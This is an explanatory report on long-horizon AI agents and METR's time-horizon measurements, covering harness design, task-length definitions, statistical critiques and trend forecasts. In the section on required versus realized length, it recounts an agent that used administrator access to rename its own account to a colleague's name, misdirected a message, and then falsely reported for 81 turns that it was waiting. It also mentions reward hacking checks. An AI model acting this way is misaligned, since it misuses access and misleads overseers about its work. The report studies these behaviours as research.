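# Measured progress on long-horizon autonomous AI work and the obstacles that remain

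## What long autonomous work means for an AI system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent can search files, edit code, run programs, fill in web forms or send messages, and continue for minutes, hours or days before it delivers anything. By 2026 the best agents were finishing some software tasks that take a skilled person longer than a working day.

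People call this work autonomous to the extent that no person takes part in the decisions, and long-horizon when reaching the goal takes many actions. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) treats the two as separate axes, and work can be one without the other. For example, an agent can run a two-minute errand with nobody watching, and a manager can approve every step of a month-long project. Most of the debate is about work that is both. That debate is needlessly hard to follow, partly because "long" has at least three meanings.

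### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in and produces text in small units called tokens (a word or part of one). Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A model cannot open a file by itself. It can only output a request to open one, which another program, called the harness, must act on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the system as model plus harness, and compares the harness to a horse's, which turns the animal's strength in a useful direction. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the model reasons and proposes steps, while the harness determines what the model sees, which actions it can take, what happens to errors and how the state of the work is preserved.

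*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single instruction.

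The harness sends everything back because the model retains nothing between calls. The prompt must contain whatever the model needs to know about the work so far, but the context window limits its length. This window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can use in a single call, and long jobs outgrow it. When the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues, a procedure called compaction. The substitute leaves out details, any of which may turn out to matter two hundred steps later.

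A long task does not strictly need a long context window, because a harness can summarize earlier work heavily enough to fit a short one. Even a model with a very large window can begin each session with no memory of the last. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that researchers conflate three things: how many steps a task requires, how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next.

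Agents normally start each session blank because their weights usually stay fixed during use. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating the weights continually. Some experiments do update them, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares this approach with updating the context. But an agent that spent Monday learning its way around a program usually knows no more about it on Tuesday unless the harness saved some notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*.

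Models are hard to compare because a score depends on both the model and its harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Fixes like this are based on a guess about what the model cannot do alone, and the next model may not need them.

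### One job from instruction to result

Django, a large open-source framework for building websites, can store short notices for users ("your changes were saved"), and a developer can attach a label to each notice. Someone reported that a notice stored with an empty label came back with no label at all, which is different to a program. *ReProAgent* (2026), which presents an agent that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs, uses this bug as a worked example and traces it to one function in one file. The error occurs when Django writes the notice, but the symptom appears later, when Django reads it back.

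An agent's run on that report would go roughly like this. The harness puts the report in the prompt and provides tools for running commands, searching, reading and editing. The model first requests to run a short script that stores a notice with an empty label and retrieves it. The harness runs the script and returns the output, in which the label is missing. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) contains instructions for this sort of work. They require the agent to reproduce the failure first, on the ground that an agent that cannot trigger a failure on demand does not yet understand it, and they forbid any edit until the agent can name the cause.

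Next the model requests a search for every place in the code that handles the label. The harness returns a list of files and line numbers, and the model requests the most likely file, where it finds the function that prepares notices for storage. The function keeps the label only if it counts as "true". Python, the language Django is written in, treats empty text as false, so an empty label is lost. The model requests a one-line edit that makes the function check whether a label exists instead. It then runs the script again, runs Django's existing tests, and writes a closing message. Each of these steps has a thought, an action and an observation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses the same format for such runs when looking for the first wrong step.

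The software does little to enforce that sensible order. In the fault-tracing agent of *CLEW* (2026), the harness enforces limits on tool calls and turns. The model is only instructed to work backward from the symptom and admit gaps in the evidence, and it may fail to do so.

A machine can quickly check the result of the Django job by confirming that the script that failed now succeeds and that the other tests still pass. A task with a quick automatic check of success is called a verifiable task. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, are verifiable, but plenty of other work is not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers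 can also use the automatic checks that score test runs to train models through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a passing result. Tests therefore tend to cover the work that models have had the best chance to practise, and their results are likely to overstate how well models do on work in general.

### Three meanings of "long"

The first meaning of "long" is the time a task takes a human. METR defines a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would usually be quicker. This time is a measure of the task's difficulty and doesn't depend on how long the agent takes.

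The second is the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look fewer things up and often write code in one go. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports results on 77 tasks, each with a three-hour limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of them, 34 within the first hour, with a median of 24 minutes.

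Running time also depends on factors unrelated to the task. The model Hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task on that benchmark, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its steps were so slow that it completed fewer than 80 in three hours. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts tokens instead of clock time, because clock time reflects both the model's speed and delays in the test software, and because a team of agents can do far more computation in an hour than one agent.

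The third meaning of "long" is the number of tokens or steps an agent uses. These counts are easier to reproduce than clock time, but they also vary with the agent. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 147 steps per solved task and MiniMax M3 took 218. The counts rise with the time a task takes people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that agents used between 301 and 450 steps on 18.9% of the tasks that people find easy and on 42.9% of the hard ones. Difficulty for agents tracks human time less closely, and 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for the agents.

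If an agent ran for thirty hours, then, the task may have been hard, or the model slow, or the agent stuck.

### Required length and realized length

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon, *H\**, as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, from the first search to the checkout. If an agent spends fifty actions failing at one part of a simple task, *H\** stays the same, so the measure separates long tasks from short ones on which an agent gets stuck. Calculating *H\** requires knowing the ideal route, from an expert's demonstration, a formal specification or a program that can solve the task, and for much real work nobody knows it.

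In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the required horizon from the realized horizon and note that repeated failure can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. In their running example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the renamed account and misdirected message were the only changes the agent made to its environment.

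METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces, so volume alone does not make a task long either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. Searching ten million words for specific pieces of information can be split up in the same way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. Fixing the Django fault would become a long task in this way if the one-line edit broke another part of the site, and fixing that part exposed an older fault in the storage code. Later steps would then depend on earlier ones, and an uncaught error at step 12 would carry forward to step 300.

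Not every benchmark follows METR's definition of length. Wang, Bai and colleagues use two methods to lengthen their test tasks, one of which is to join several independent tasks into a single workflow. The required length is then the sum of the parts plus the overhead of switching between them and checking that work on one has not disturbed another. Under METR's definition, only that overhead seems to count as real length. Tests labelled "long-horizon" can differ on this point, so it helps to check how their tasks were made long.

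### What a judge has to test

A good result on one kind of long work is weak evidence about the others. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that sustaining many steps, operating computers and producing office documents have been studied separately, while a real assignment may need all of these at once. Judging whether a system can do long work alone involves assessing four abilities. First, it must work across domains. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects results over all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Second, the system must keep acting over an extended run without losing track of the task. Third, it must use the digital tools that people use, including graphical interfaces. Fourth, when a job is big enough to divide, several agents must work in parallel without interfering with each other.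 *Stateless Language Agents* records two agents overlapping on the same feature even though one had posted a note claiming it.

Two suspected obstacles affect all these abilities. The first is learning from experience, because the model's weights are fixed. A person is better at a job after six months than in the first week, and it is unclear how far saved notes can replace that lasting improvement, though *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports gains from an outside memory alone. The second is judgment when feedback comes late or never, as in deciding which experiment to spend the next three months on. Training with automatic checks is poorly suited to teaching this, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding in METR's latest tests.

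Forecasters care about this because task length in human hours seems possible to extrapolate, and because AI research itself involves long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. This task length, called the "time horizon", was about five hours at the time. By early March a newer model had an estimated time horizon of twelve hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts use the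 wrong numbers. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times those in Google's.

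## Measuring task length by human working time

Cotra's forecasts and Naam's objection both concern time horizons, which METR began publishing in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare. A score of 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another, and benchmarks saturate (the best models pass nearly everything) more and more quickly. Human working time puts very different models on one scale, from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about two seconds, to agents that do a day's programming.

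### Timing people

METR begins with self-contained, verifiable tasks. Each has written instructions, a scoring program and any code or data required. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, the largest, covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has a handful of machine learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each. SWAA has 66 single-step questions, such as which of four files is a shell script, that each take one to 30 seconds. The longer tasks include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), inferring from examples how to convert one data format into another (56 minutes), and getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours).

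METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it finds them mainly through its staff's professional networks. They must have a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and pass a qualification task in their field. On HCAST they work in the same software environment as the agents, while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. METR's own employees answered the SWAA questions. They used a special web app because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

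A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. A few people take several times longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives their times less influence. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts agents' results better than the ordinary average does. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%.

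Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend this exclusion partly by arguing that many failures had little to do with the task. The pay scheme made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings, and some people lacked the right expertise. But when only the quickest people finish a task, its recorded length is too short. As a check, the team calculated a time horizon for the people themselves, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The result was about 1.5 hours, which the team considers artificially low.

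If nobody completes a task, or nobody tries it, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

### Fitting the curve

METR next chooses a harness for the agent using a small, separate set of tasks. It then does six independent runs of every task in the main suite (the 2025 paper used about eight), with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may have passed by reward hacking, and several reviewers decide the scores. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task awards points, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

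METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- *t* is the task's length in human working time.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
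- *e* is the constant 2.718.

The logarithms are to base 2, so the difference between them is the number of doublings that separate the task from the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and *p* is one half. METR fits *h* and *β* by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, given the task lengths. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each of nine similar puzzles therefore counts a third as much as a task that is alone in its family.

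The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

$$t_q = h \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 5 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour. The same curve predicts 35% success on ten-hour tasks and 23% on twenty-hour tasks. If the log-odds fell by 1.0 per doubling instead, the 80% horizon would be 1.9 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the fivefold gap in the first case is typical.

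### What a horizon does and does not mean

A model with a 5-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on five-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

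The 80% and 50% horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is mostly not a separate measurement of reliability. Results at one end of the curve move the other end. METR (2026) demonstrated this in a March note on its modelling choices, using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

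Other reasonable curve shapes changed that model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Until someone resolves this dispute, the 80% figures are less trustworthy than the 50% ones.

Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and no published horizon uses a success rate that high. The example curve gives a 99% horizon of about 90 seconds, but that figure is calculated, not measured. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

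Horizons also depend on whose time METR uses, and METR times newcomers to a project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors who were new to the code with its maintainers, using real issues from one of METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both solutions received full marks. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes to be usable. Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

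If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take an experienced maintainer about 30 to 90 minutes. This range is a rough guide at best, because the experiment covered only a few issues in one repository. Still, it shows why an 8-hour horizon should not be read as a day's work by an established member of staff.

### The January 2026 suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of tasks with a suite of 228, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 others. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central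 estimate.

METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The 5 are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the suite contains exactly five of them, and their eight-hour length is a time limit that METR set. If so, no task of eight hours or more has a length measured by timing people until they finished.

The shortage is milder among shorter tasks, but it remains. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all task lengths as expert judgments. The 66 SWAA questions, which take only seconds, lower that share because METR timed people on all of them. Without them 162 tasks remain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 with lengths from human attempts. About four in ten of the tasks that take a minute or more therefore have an estimated length. METR compared estimates with human times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80%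 of estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length. A single person's time is not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of 3.

Changing the tasks changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time (the period in which the best horizon doubles) went from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one. At 165 days, horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year, and at 131 days about 6.9-fold. The line became steeper because the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones:

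| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR switched to different testing software at the same time, but attributes only a small share of the changes to the switch. The two calculations also use slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time falls just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

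A handful of tasks can shift a single model's horizon even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks in case models had trained on them. Most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than any statistical choice.

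The suite also has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tries to raise this limit. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take far longer than those in the original suite.

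### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026 and refitted METR's data. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a spline, a smooth curve that can rise steeply in some places and gently in others. They required the curve never to fall and used the same one for every model, so that it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

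The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was on average hardly more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to draw it, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on data not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared the spline with a version of METR's formula that has a single slope for all models, which predicts better than the published version on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The spline predicted better than the single-slope version on all 12. Much of the gain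 came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as one would expect if the flat stretch is real.

Part of the explanation may be how people spend their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. That time lengthens the task on METR's scale without making it much harder for an agent.

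The correction mainly changes the horizons of models from the GPT-4 period. It matters little for judging today's agents, because the spline and METR's formula nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart seems to rank models reliably even where its minutes are inaccurate.

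Extrapolation is more vulnerable to error because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, say between two days and two weeks, the task length agents can handle could jump with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, real progress would look like a stall.

### Errors in the human times

METR's standard calculation treats each task length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, accounted for uncertainty from failed human attempts, tasks with only a few successful attempts, and tasks whose length is a guess. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 5-hour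 horizon could actually be anywhere from about 2.2 to 11.5 hours.

The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task length is overestimated by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new model's stays the same. A claim that horizons double every few months can therefore be reliable even when the claim that a particular agent has a 5-hour horizon is not.

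It isn't clear whether the horizons are too high or too low. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because a person's failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR's March note suggests that horizons may instead be too high, because the longest tasks in a noisy set probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The two corrections address different errors, and no published estimate combines them yet.

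An error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time. If METR's more capable contractors tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, recent models' measured horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. The January note raises a similar worry about the long tasks that nobody timed. If the estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

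## How the time horizon has grown and where the trend points

In under eight years, the longest measured time horizon has grown from about two seconds, for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, to about a working week, for 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra. The table gives 50% horizons for models that had the longest or nearly the longest horizon on METR's chart when METR measured them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval and remarks |
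|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2 seconds | from the 2025 paper |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 suite |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | January 2026 suite, before the March correction |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | January 2026 suite, before the March correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min on the old suite; upper end about 12 hours on the January 2026 suite |
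| GPT-5.2 (late 2025) | 6 h 34 min | before the March correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | around 16 hours or more | at or past the limit of the January 2026 suite |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 40 hours | November 2026 suite, human times mostly estimated |

The correction in the table dates from 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The figures for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may therefore be up to a quarter too high.

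The top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times the bottom. That is a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest estimated pace. So in February the chart could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend, on it or well behind it.

METR also warns that its results page is not a complete record of the strongest models. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because of broken infrastructure and checks for reward hacking, and METR skips some releases. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were missing from the page after its May update. New models also do not always set a record. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, notes that GPT-5.3-Codex had a slightly shorter horizon than GPT-5.2 (390 minutes versus 394) despite a much better score on a test of command-line work.

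### The pace of growth

The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months on average. The growth was uneven. METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025. METR's figure for models since 2023 was 131 days in January 2026 and 123 days by late February, before the correction, with an interval of 100 to 149 days.

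The difference between these doubling times compounds. Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and one of three and a half months multiplies it by nearly 11.

METR fits an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. Moss, whose objection to the 80% horizons came up earlier, argues that METR's data cannot distinguish between the candidate trajectories at all.

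Progress on other measures also sped up, though perhaps only for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused their training on these fields, where programs can check the answers. Another test, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models (models trained to write out long chains of thought before answering), so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

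### How the old suite ran out

Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires both tasks it usually passes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026, tasks that the newest models usually failed were running short. When METR introduced its enlarged suite in January, it said the suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

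If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier worked example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on about 56% of them, so it would succeed more often than it fails at every length in the suite. The fitting program would still estimate a horizon for that model, but the estimate would depend on the slope, which comes largely from shorter tasks, and on a few long tasks whose lengths are mostly guesses.

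On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted the notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The timing implies that the model had reached about 16 hours. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

The suite may also have understated what agents could do with very clear instructions. Cotra points to agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected or a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. Cotra concludes that the horizon on extremely well-specified software tasks was already above 100 hours in March, when the official figure was 12 hours. A C compiler has a published standard and many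 existing test programs, so an agent can check its progress at any time. Most of METR's tasks are less precisely specified.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a set of much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used them in the update of 20 November 2026, along with tasks that were more open-ended, including tests of judgment on which models did worse. With the longer tasks, METR could again place the leading models on its chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

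Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At the central rate, horizons grow 10-fold in a year, compared with 5.5-fold at the slow end of the interval and more than 50-fold at the fast end. The interval excludes the original estimate of seven months but includes the January suite's estimate of 131 days (4.3 months). The update is therefore good evidence that the faster pace has held, but weak evidence that it has increased further.

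Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, and one likely reason is the amount of human work needed to measure them. Having three people spend 40 hours each on 30 tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the whole 2025 paper. Independent errors in the estimates would partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate would not. If the new long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the work-week horizon is nearer 20 hours than 40. The trend is then also slower than it looks, because the older models' horizons rest on shorter tasks with measured times and would not shrink in the same way.

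A simple extrapolation of the trend reaches 200 hours, or five work weeks, in July 2027. The number of doublings *n* between a current horizon *h*₀ and a later one *h*₁, and the wait *T* at a doubling time *d*, are

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right), \qquad T = n \times d$$

Going from 40 to 200 hours is a fivefold increase, or 2.32 doublings (log₂ 5). At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 8.4 months. At the ends of the interval, it takes 4.9 or 11.4 months, until roughly April or the end of October 2027. If growth immediately returned to the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 16 months, until about March 2028.

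That range covers only the uncertainty about the pace, but the starting point is also uncertain. If errors in the human times shift it in either direction by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for the January suite, today's horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the central rate, it would then reach 200 hours in four to thirteen months.

### What the projection depends on

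*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which developers scaled up from a small share of their computing budgets. They could multiply that share by ten while it was small, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post cites an estimate that the total grows by a factor of three to four each year. By this reasoning the fast pace is temporary, though the post says that better harnesses, progress on continual learning, or AI that speeds up AI research could prolong it.

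The last of these would bend the line upward. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months, which would imply an infinite horizon in three years. Yet the horizon would reach 200 hours after 7.8 months, compared with 8.4 if the doubling time stayed constant, and that difference is too small to see in data this noisy. People who accept all of METR's data can therefore still make very different forecasts for 2029.

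The projection also assumes that tasks keep getting harder as they take people longer, even beyond the lengths anyone has tested. Cotra gives a reason to expect another range there in which difficulty stays flat, as Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which is that longer jobs are easier to divide. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is also hard to divide. A month-long job divides fairly well, and a project of several person-years nearly always consists of smaller milestones that different people can take on.

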